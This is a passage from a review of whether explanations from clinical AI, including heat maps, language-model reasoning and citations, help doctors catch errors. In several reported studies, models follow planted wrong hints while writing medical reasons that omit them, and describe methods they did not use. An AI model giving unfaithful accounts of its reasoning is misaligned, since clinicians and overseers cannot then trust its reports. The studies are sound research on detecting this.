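In the JAMA experiment, the advice was wrong and the heat map gave some indication of why. A Chinese team instead paired a tool's ordinary advice with false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds, at least a week apart. They worked first alone, then with the network's recommendation, and finally with both the recommendation and a list of the factors behind it. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

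| | Alone | With recommendation | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from the explanation alone (1.01 to 0.89 units) was not statistically significant. Clinicians' confidence rose at every step. Less experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate with the full system. Senior clinicians' accuracy changed little, but they still grew more confident.

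Without telling the clinicians, the team then replaced the real explanations for 10 cases with nonsense. They shuffled the factors and their supposed effects, and experts checked that no item made medical sense by chance. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially among junior doctors.

Clinicians were therefore paying some attention to what the explanations said. It is less clear whether they were wrong to respond as they did. The team measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a doctor who noticed that an explanation was nonsense and became less confident could have received a lower score for a sensible reaction. Because only the explanations were false, the test shows that a bad explanation can reduce the benefit of useful advice, but not whether a good explanation would help clinicians notice bad advice.

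The team also made the genuine explanations more plausible in a way that may have made them less faithful to the network that chose the dose. After three specialists reviewed early versions, the engineers added penalties for explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge. One penalty made the explanation method less likely to report that a fall in blood sugar had raised the recommended insulin dose. Experts judged 52.5% of the explanation items fully correct before the changes and 74.3% after them. But the penalties applied only to the explanation method, not to the network. If the network did raise the dose because a patient's blood sugar was falling, the display would now be less likely to reveal this dangerous error.

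### Results when the advice is usually right

Most experiments report clinicians' overall performance across a set of cases. Ud Din and colleagues describe one of the better ones, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. Only the prediction made a significant difference. The heat maps always came last, so practice could explain some of the extra 0.8 points. The figures combine scans on which the AI was right with any on which it was wrong, so they cannot show whether the heat maps helped the neurosurgeons notice the AI's errors.

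Only 6 of the 51 imaging studies in the same review explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the tool had misclassified. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the tool in 86% of the misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust or confidence found that explanations increased it, so a manager who read only about trust would get a much more favourable impression than the results on errors support.

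An experiment from outside medicine separates correct from incorrect advice unusually clearly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 members of the public whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI advised them based on each car's photographs and written specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right about 12 of them. Some participants also saw a short explanation, and some saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone.

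| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts too | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. Showing two separate verdicts made them significantly worse at rejecting it. People took agreement between the verdicts as proof that the AI was right, although it was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. Conflicting verdicts might have warned people of an error, but seeing them did not change people's decisions.

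Medical tools increasingly combine sources in the same way, and it would be natural to tell a doctor that the X-ray and the blood tests both suggest pneumonia. She might be more sceptical than someone judging a used car. The agreement might also be good evidence in a real tool, whereas the researchers had deliberately made it worthless. Nor did the participants trust the advice blindly. They overrode correct advice about twice as often as incorrect advice, and would have done better by accepting all of it.

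### Opacity, explanation and over-reliance

There is little evidence that clinicians over-rely more on unexplained advice than on explained advice. In the JAMA experiment, the biased model misled clinicians by similar amounts with and without explanations. The chemotherapy study suggests, if anything, more reliance when an explanation is present. Opacity may still contribute to over-reliance, but adding an explanation to an opaque tool does not seem to reduce it much.

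The JAMA experiment tested a tool that was opaque with or without heat maps, so it did not compare an opaque model with an interpretable one. An interpretable score can offer much more specific clues than a patch of colour. For example, it can show that a missing blood test was counted as normal. These experiments do not show whether busy doctors would notice such clues.

The usual heat maps seem to help clinicians little, if at all, in detecting errors. Other kinds of explanation may do better. Ud Din and colleagues found more encouraging results for displays that show similar past cases or name recognisable medical features. In one study of such displays, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. However, 33 of the 51 studies they reviewed involved 10 or fewer clinicians, and they rated only 8 as having a low risk of bias.

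The effect may also depend on the reader's expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on diagnosing skin disease in which lay people showed more automation bias when given explanations, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. This fits the insulin study, where false explanations did the most harm to junior doctors. Explanations may therefore give the least protection to the people who most need help, because recognising a bad explanation takes some of the same knowledge as recognising a bad answer.

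Vignettes could exaggerate or understate the problem. Clinicians answering an online survey have no patient to worry about, so they may accept advice they would question on a ward, but on a ward they may have less time to question it. The little evidence from live care suggests that AI influences clinicians less there than in experiments. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 doctors received accurate predictions with heat maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. The Copenhagen dispatchers also seem to have ignored their alert. Both findings ease the concern about over-reliance, but they also suggest that the tools did little to improve care.

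The errors in these experiments were also unusual. The biased models in the JAMA experiment relied on clearly irrelevant information, and the heat maps showed this about as plainly as a heat map can. If clinicians miss that, they will probably also miss a subtler fault, such as a network that focuses on the right part of the lung but misclassifies a scar as pneumonia. But half of the AI vignettes came from a biased model, far more than in normal use, and each clinician saw only three of these biased vignettes. Someone who used the same tool for months might learn to recognize its errors, but might also stop looking at the heat maps after seeing many unremarkable ones.

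### Changing how the tool presents its advice

If explanations are not enough, a hospital can change what the clinician sees and when. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that help people understand the system, such as explanations and displays of certainty, from those that make them weigh the evidence for themselves. The second kind includes "cognitive forcing", which means designing the software so that people cannot accept its advice without some thought.

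In a simple version, clinicians record their own judgement before they see the tool's answer. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes a survey in which doctors assessed 20 chest X-rays this way. For each X-ray, they first said whether they thought the patient had a collapsed lung, then saw the AI's marks on the image and said whether they would order a CT scan. A doctor who answers first has at least looked at the image, and she can see when her answer differs from the tool's. A hospital that kept both answers could also count how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the tool's answer.

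The evidence that such measures work is promising but mostly indirect. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but required more effort. The eye-tracking study also had doctors choose a dose before seeing the AI's, but it had no comparison group that saw the AI's dose first, so it did not test whether choosing first helps. Writing down an answer first may also make a doctor reluctant to abandon it when the tool is right.

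Recording a judgement first suits image reading, where there is one scan and one decision. It suits the invented sepsis alert less well, because nurses cannot estimate every patient's risk each time the software recalculates it. A nurse could perhaps record her level of concern once, when a patient first develops a fever, and then look at the score. That might have helped the junior doctor who let a low score delay a blood test.

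Other proposals add friction. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the researchers who found that clinicians skipped explanations worked with eight of the clinicians to design alternatives. Their ideas included a confirmation step before a decision takes effect, suggestions that challenge the user's assumptions, and training. The two imaging studies in which explanations improved safety also used such measures. One slowed the user down, and the other presented contrasting explanations in what its creators called a "judicial" design. Extra steps take time, however, and clinicians who already find it easier to click and move on may soon confirm decisions by reflex.

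A more radical approach is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, again with cases of acute respiratory failure. After three cases without AI, some clinicians saw all of the tool's predictions for the next six, while others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong. The table covers the conditions for which the tool's advice was likely to be wrong.

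| | Unaided | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the advice stopped it from prompting unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still omitted needed treatments as often as if they had seen the wrong advice, and significantly more often than when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken the absence of advice about a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions that the tool did mention may also have come to mind more easily. Missing a treatment can be worse for these patients than giving an unnecessary one, so hiding the advice could do harm even though overall accuracy improved.

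Experience may reduce this effect. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, accuracy returned to its unaided level when the software hid the bad advice. The others regained only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. The researchers did not plan the study to compare these groups, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be doctors, so the difference may have other causes. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide, whereas a real tool would have to detect its wrong predictions without them.

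## Do a language model's stated reasons and citations show whether its answer is sound?

Unlike a heat map, a language model can produce an explanation in ordinary sentences. Suppose the junior doctor with the feverish patient pastes the notes into a language model and asks whether sepsis is likely. The reply is that sepsis is unlikely because the blood pressure is normal, the pulse has settled since the morning and a recent cold explains the fever. She can follow every step, and the reply reads like a note from a sensible colleague. She still needs to know whether those reasons influenced the answer at all, and whether reading them will help her notice if it is wrong.

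### How a model can write reasons it did not use

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it runs all the text so far through billions of weights, calculates how likely every possible next piece is, and selects one. It produces a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning written before or with its answer, in the same way. This reasoning can affect the answer because each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, and it often improves the answer by letting the model work through a hard problem in smaller parts. But the reasoning doesn't show the calculations that produced each word, so a tool can write pages of it and still be opaque.

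*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced the internal calculations of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table, with a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. That method was plausible and would give the right sum, but the model's description left out the lookup.

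A model can also correct an error without saying so. For example, it may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct figure of 13 cm in the next step. Anyone who followed the written steps exactly would reach a different answer from the model's.

Barez and colleagues say a chain of thought is faithful only if changing a stated step can change the answer, the answer depends on the stated steps and not on something else, and the steps include every major factor, though not every calculation. They also ask for sound logic, but this seems separate from faithfulness, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to include the bad reasoning.

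Many researchers nonetheless treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and estimated that 217 relied on them in this way for a central claim, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

A doctor using a commercial product may not see the chain of thought. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, products may hide it, replace it with a summary by a smaller model, or display only a label such as "analysing". The model writes the reasons in its final reply separately, and they may differ from both the hidden reasoning and the model's underlying calculation.

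### Removing the stated reasons

One way to test whether a model used a stated reason is to remove the information behind it and see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and, for each step, copied the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then blanked out those words, one step at a time, and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

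Nine out of ten stated reasons appeared to make no difference when the researchers blanked them out, but blanking out a phrase doesn't always remove the fact. One question concerned a baby with "recurrent bacterial infections". After the researchers removed that phrase, the next sentence still described his repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections. The baby also had silver hair, pale skin and an unusual blood film, which together point strongly to one rare disease among the five options.

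Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and they take this as likely evidence that the models had made up the reasons afterwards. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because ChatGPT had originally given only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Removals corrected the answer in 31% of cases where it had been wrong and spoiled it in 5% of cases where it had been right, so ChatGPT's accuracy over all the altered questions fell slightly, from 92% to 90%.

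Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned the same idea into a score. Six models, five of them with weights that anyone can download, answered 150 exam questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. If C is the set of cited concepts and A(q) is the model's answer to question q, the score is

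score = |{c in C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

The score is the number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer, divided by the total number of cited concepts. In a worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, and the mother took lithium while pregnant. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would most likely find a low level of parathyroid hormone. It cited five concepts: abnormal features present from birth, heart defects, the mother's use of substances, a genetic condition called DiGeorge syndrome, and underactive parathyroid glands. Removing either the abnormal features or the mother's substance use left the answer unchanged, while removing any of the other three changed it. The score was therefore 3/5, or 0.60.

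Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. Bolla and colleagues call the rest "cited but unused", but the test does not show that they were unused.

### Why an unnecessary reason may still be a real one

Suppose a model answers "heart attack" whenever a patient with chest pain has either a clearly abnormal heart tracing or a clearly abnormal blood test. One such patient has both, and the model cites both.

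| Findings left in the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Tracing and blood test | Heart attack |
| Tracing only | Heart attack |
| Blood test only | Heart attack |
| Neither | Indigestion |

Removing either finding alone does not change the model's answer, so the score is 0/2, although the model used both findings and reported them correctly. SHAP, which averages over different orders of adding the inputs, would give each finding half the credit. A second model that ignored the blood test but cited it anyway would score 1/2, because only removing the tracing would change its answer. It would score higher than the first model even though its explanation is less faithful.

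In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the same objection to the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues: removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information still in the question. Both teams suggest that future work remove several findings together, which would help to distinguish the two.

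This could explain the oddest result. Correct answers scored 0.212 on average and wrong answers 0.398, and scores were lowest on the questions most models got right. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach easy answers by a shortcut and add plausible reasons afterwards. They may be right, but an easy question is often easy because it contains several clues that each point to the answer, and a model that used all of them would also score close to zero.

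Chance, by contrast, raises the score. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gives its usual answer in nine runs out of ten, two runs of an unaltered question will disagree about 18% of the time. Such a model could score about 0.18 even if the researchers removed nothing. The formula doesn't subtract these chance changes, and scores were higher for the questions on which a model's answers varied more. The same doubt applies to the newborn's case. The paper's summary of the case doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, which is a conclusion from the findings, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

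The 23.3% figure could therefore be too low or too high an estimate of the share of stated reasons that the models used. It is still a useful warning that a doctor cannot assume the answer would have been different if a stated reason had been false.

Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. Pairs of models in this study gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. A hospital that used two models to check each other might get the same answer for different reasons. However, even one model's concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% from one run to the next, so differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on concepts.

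### Editing the question and the reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details instead of deleting them. In one example, a model correctly named the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. They also changed patients' age or sex, the severity of an illness and whether a symptom was present. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

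Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and agreed that 98.5% did not clearly call for a different answer. The concern is that the new detail so rarely appeared in the written reasoning. The detail might still have affected a model's answer without appearing there, so Xu and colleagues added two tests that don't depend on what the reasoning mentions. They deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and let the model continue, and the median change in accuracy was about zero. They also asked nine of the models to answer without reasoning, and the median model did about as well as it had with reasoning.

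Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer. The tests give fairly good evidence that these models could answer these questions without their written steps. But the researchers left the question visible when they damaged the reasoning, so a model could solve it again. Most of the 14 models were small, and the researchers had no reasoning text from the three commercial ones. Written steps must matter more for problems that a model cannot solve without them.

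### Reasons that leave out the real influence

Adding a misleading hint is a more direct test than removing a reason, because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each exam question saying that one wrong option was correct. They checked whether the model chose that option and whether its short explanation mentioned the hint.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Followed wrong hint | Mentioned hint |
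|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The hints clearly caused most of these errors, yet ChatGPT and Gemini gave medical reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but followed it in 80% of cases whether or not it did so. The researchers searched for set phrases about the hint, so they may have missed subtler references. The test is also somewhat artificial, because a model may treat "the correct answer is B" as reliable information from the user, and the models had only two to four sentences to explain their answers. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. Afolabi and colleagues also tested a subtler influence, giving the models three examples in which B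 was correct, and it had almost no effect on how often they chose B.

Something like a wrong hint can easily occur in a hospital. A doctor may record a mistaken diagnosis that others copy from note to note until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) give this example in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* to explain why they tested two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 medical questions. One kind gave invented evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after invented evidence and 49% of the time after a bare assertion. An assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of the option by 71 percentage points if it appeared to come from an authority, but by only 4 if it appeared to come from the patient.

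The researchers then compared a model's reasoning with its final reply on a subset of 1,153 questions. The open model gpt-oss-120b, whose full reasoning anyone can read, mentioned the misleading sentence in at least 94% of its chains of thought. Its final replies omitted the bare assertion 93% of the time. GPT-5.4's replies omitted it 87% of the time, and 61% of the replies that omitted it gave the wrong option. A doctor who read only the reply would usually have seen no sign of what had influenced it.

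The full reasoning was also much more useful for catching errors. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave another language model guidance on what such influence looks like and had it search for affected answers. When it read an open model's reasoning, it caught 78% of the affected answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It caught no more than 32% when it read any model's final reply. The leading commercial developers withhold the full reasoning, so their customers cannot run this check.

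A model's written reasoning can also carry the influence of a misleading sentence that it never mentions. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which a small open model had reached the wrong answer without referring to the misleading sentence in the question. They cut each chain off at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without that sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the sentence had contained invented evidence, the model typically gave the wrong answer at least half the time once it had about a third of the original reasoning. When the sentence had been a bare assertion, it needed almost three quarters. The written steps therefore affected the answer, unlike the decorative reasoning that Xu and colleagues found, but they would not have shown a reader where the error began. The result for bare assertions is weaker evidence that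 the steps mattered, because by that point the reasoning may already have been close to stating its conclusion.

### Does displayed reasoning invite deference?

If the reasons can be wrong about the model, they may also give readers unearned confidence in it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* suggests how this could happen. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" are typical of a person thinking, so readers begin to treat the software as something that thinks. That alone would not make them defer to it, since they would not trust just anyone to calculate a drug dose. They defer if they also treat the software as an epistemic authority, and computers' reputation for precision encourages this. The reasons may then replace the reader's own weighing of the evidence when they should only add to it.

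The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment, but it cites some suggestive results. In one earlier study, clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, people trusted a language model's answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. In a small study by Afolabi and colleagues, five doctors and ten members of the public rated replies to 30 real medical questions from an online forum. The doctors' ratings clearly separated the better models from the worse, while the public rated all three models favourably and similarly.

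The authors want developers and trainers to discourage people from asking models for reasons. They argue that even perfectly faithful reasons would not solve the problem, because people may still accept a wrong answer after reading a faithful account of how the model reached it. Experiments are needed to test whether displaying reasons does more harm than good, and the largest one on doctors suggests that it does not.

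### Written reasoning and 101 radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans, typing the diagnosis in their own words. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: an answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

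| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct. The accuracy of the ranked list counts only its first diagnosis. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the list in 80% of cases.

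Radiologists who saw written reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only when written reasoning is compared with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with written reasoning as with a bare answer. They followed correct diagnoses a little more often with written reasoning (91% to 94%) than with a bare answer (81% to 90%).

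GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave only an answer. One extra correct answer in 20 could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, a large part of the 7.2-point difference, even if nobody read the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Written reasoning then had no significant effect. They point out that this also removed the cases in which AI support made the most difference. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, written reasoning still did better than the answer alone.

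The experiment is good evidence that these radiologists did better with this output than without AI, but much weaker evidence that the reasons themselves improved their judgement. The figure for wrong diagnoses with written reasoning comes from only 4 cases and 23 radiologists, and the cases with wrong diagnoses differed between formats. GPT-4 is also an old model, and on these cases it was more accurate alone than any of the groups of radiologists.

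The result for the ranked list is perhaps the most surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. The radiologists didn't notice any difference and rated the three formats as similarly helpful.

The experiment did not test whether GPT-4's reasoning was faithful, and the radiologists may not have needed it to be. A sentence pointing out a ring-shaped lesion on a scan gives a radiologist something to look for, whether or not the lesion influenced GPT-4's answer.

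### Citations and wrong advice

A citation seems to give a firmer basis for trust because the reader can check the answer against a source outside the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built a dermatology assistant called CORA to study how doctors use citations (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, passes the most relevant extracts to a language model, and shows the model's answer with the extracts it cited.

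In the experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw CORA's answer and its extracts, judged whether each extract supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question. No group saw CORA's answers without the citations, either.

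Chanda and colleagues calculated two rates to measure how physicians responded when they and CORA disagreed. "Relative AI reliance" is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often physicians kept their original answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Both were about 64%, but they varied greatly with how the physician had judged the citations.

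| | No extract judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians who saw no support for CORA's wrong answer almost always kept their own correct one, but those who thought an extract supported the wrong answer usually adopted it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that an extract can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference. For example, a guideline might recommend a drug for rosacea without showing that it suits a pregnant patient.

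The study does not establish that the citations caused physicians to switch answers, although the paper's abstract comes close to claiming this, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians judged the extracts after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have judged the extracts more generously, despite instructions to keep the two questions separate. Physicians who were unsure of their original answer may also have been more likely both to see support and to switch. The lower row of the table rests on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. An experiment that paired right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations could settle whether the citations cause physicians to switch.

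It was also reasonable for the physicians to give weight to support. In questions that three of them had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The table includes 144 disagreements in which the physician saw support and one side was right. CORA was right in 121 of these (84%), and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 101 (70%). They would have got more answers right by switching every time, but they would also have abandoned all 23 of their own right answers. Abandoning one correct diagnosis of skin cancer could matter more than correcting several answers about mild rashes.

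### Checking the stated reasons

Xu and colleagues accept that a model's reasoning may help a reader check an answer even if it did not produce that answer. The junior doctor can treat each sentence of the model's reply as a claim about her patient. She can look up the blood pressure and pulse, and she may know that a patient with early sepsis can have a normal blood pressure. If the reply cites a guideline, she can read the passage and see whether it applies to this patient. She can do all this even if the stated reasons are not faithful, but it takes time and some knowledge of the subject.

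People may rarely check the sources a model cites unless they have to. The physicians in the CORA study had to judge every extract before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. By contrast, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research on Google's AI-written search summaries, in which fewer than 1% of users clicked through to a source.

Even a careful reader can check only what the reply contains. Suppose an earlier note in the patient's record wrongly states that another doctor has ruled out sepsis. The model might rely on that note but mention only the pulse, the blood pressure and the cold. The junior doctor could confirm that all three statements are true and still send away a patient with sepsis.

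## Must a tool be explainable before medicine may rely on it?

The junior doctor could check every statement in the language model's reply and still not know what had produced its answer. Some writers conclude that she should not rely on such a tool, while others think she may if someone has shown that it is usually right about patients like hers. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers published over six years on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

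Views on this question fall roughly into two camps. One follows Alex John London, who puts accuracy first. The other follows Luciano Floridi, who wants explainability to become a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, beside autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. The division is not exact, because some who reject post hoc explanations want interpretable models instead, and others want better trials.

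### Reliability without understanding

London's argument begins with how little doctors know about treatments they already use. Nobody fully understands how paracetamol, metformin or many antidepressants work, but doctors prescribe them because they are effective. London holds that careful tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. The history of breast cancer surgery supports this. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a similar problem in drug development, where a drug that looks elegant on a screen may miss its target or have a dangerous side effect. If theories are such a weak guide, a hospital that chooses a less accurate tool because people can understand it will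 miss more diagnoses and gain little.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base this view on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. Most people trust a thermometer on these grounds. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust its doses if there is good evidence that it usually gets them right. That evidence can come from comparing its results with known answers and experimental data, from checking that they do not depend on a quirk of the model, from its past successes and failures, and from expert judgement.

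They also argue that explanations cannot do this job. If a second program reports how dose-AI reached a result, the doctor needs a reason to believe that report. If the second program is opaque too, using a third to explain it raises the same problem. This is a good argument against relying on heat maps alone, but it is weaker against an interpretable model, whose formula is the calculation itself and needs no second program to explain it.

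A tool can be reliable for one group of patients and not for another, which is an obvious difficulty for reliabilists. Suppose a program reads chest X-rays correctly for 98% of 900 ordinary patients and 68% of another 100 who have had a lobe of the lung removed. Its accuracy across all 1,000 is 95%. A doctor treating someone from the smaller group needs the 68% figure, but may not know that the program's accuracy differs for that group.

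A reliable tool can also become unreliable when circumstances change. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer tool that rightly treats doubtful scans as more serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the tool still treats those patients' scans as more serious, and some of them have surgery they do not need. The overtreatment is hard to spot because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like a patient whom surgery has cured.

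A reliabilist can reply that both cases call for more testing rather than explanations. That is right but incomplete, because somebody has to decide which groups to test and which changes to watch for. Knowing that the tool used the patient's address would help them decide.

### Are AI tools enough like drugs?

The comparison with drugs shows that medicine can accept a treatment without knowing how it works, but it doesn't show that other hospitals can learn as much from a good trial of an AI tool as from a good trial of a drug.

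Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A tablet also contains the same compound in every hospital, whereas even software that never changes depends on the data it receives. According to a paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote, one program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but could not grade many photographs at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. A disease can change too. A model that learned to recognise COVID-19 partly from loss of smell would do worse once a new variant caused that symptom less often.

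| | Drug | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| What can vary between hospitals | Patients, other medicines, dosing | All of these, plus scanners, record systems and alert thresholds |
| Changes after sale | The compound stays the same | The maker may update the model, or a supplier may change the one beneath it |
| Usual evidence before sale | Trials in patients | Often a test on stored cases |
| Watching for harm | Established systems for reporting side effects | The same duty to report serious harm, but staff may never notice a missed case |

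A drug's effects can vary over time and between patients. Antibiotics stop working as bacteria evolve, and a trial's average result may not hold for a frail patient who takes five other medicines. But pharmacologists often know roughly which differences matter. If the kidneys clear a drug, the doctor checks the patient's kidney function. With an opaque network, switching to a new scanner might not affect the results or might change them greatly, and nobody could tell which without testing it.

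Another objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium can explain why she prescribed it, even if she can't explain how it works. She knows which facts about the patient she based the decision on, and she would hesitate if the trials had included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare her patient with an AI tool's training data. That comparison is possible if the vendor has described the data, but public summaries of cleared devices often lack such details.

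A laboratory analyser may be a closer comparison to opaque clinical AI than a drug is. Few doctors could explain how an analyser measures potassium. They trust it because the laboratory's technicians regularly test their own machine on samples with known values, and stop using it if the results are wrong.

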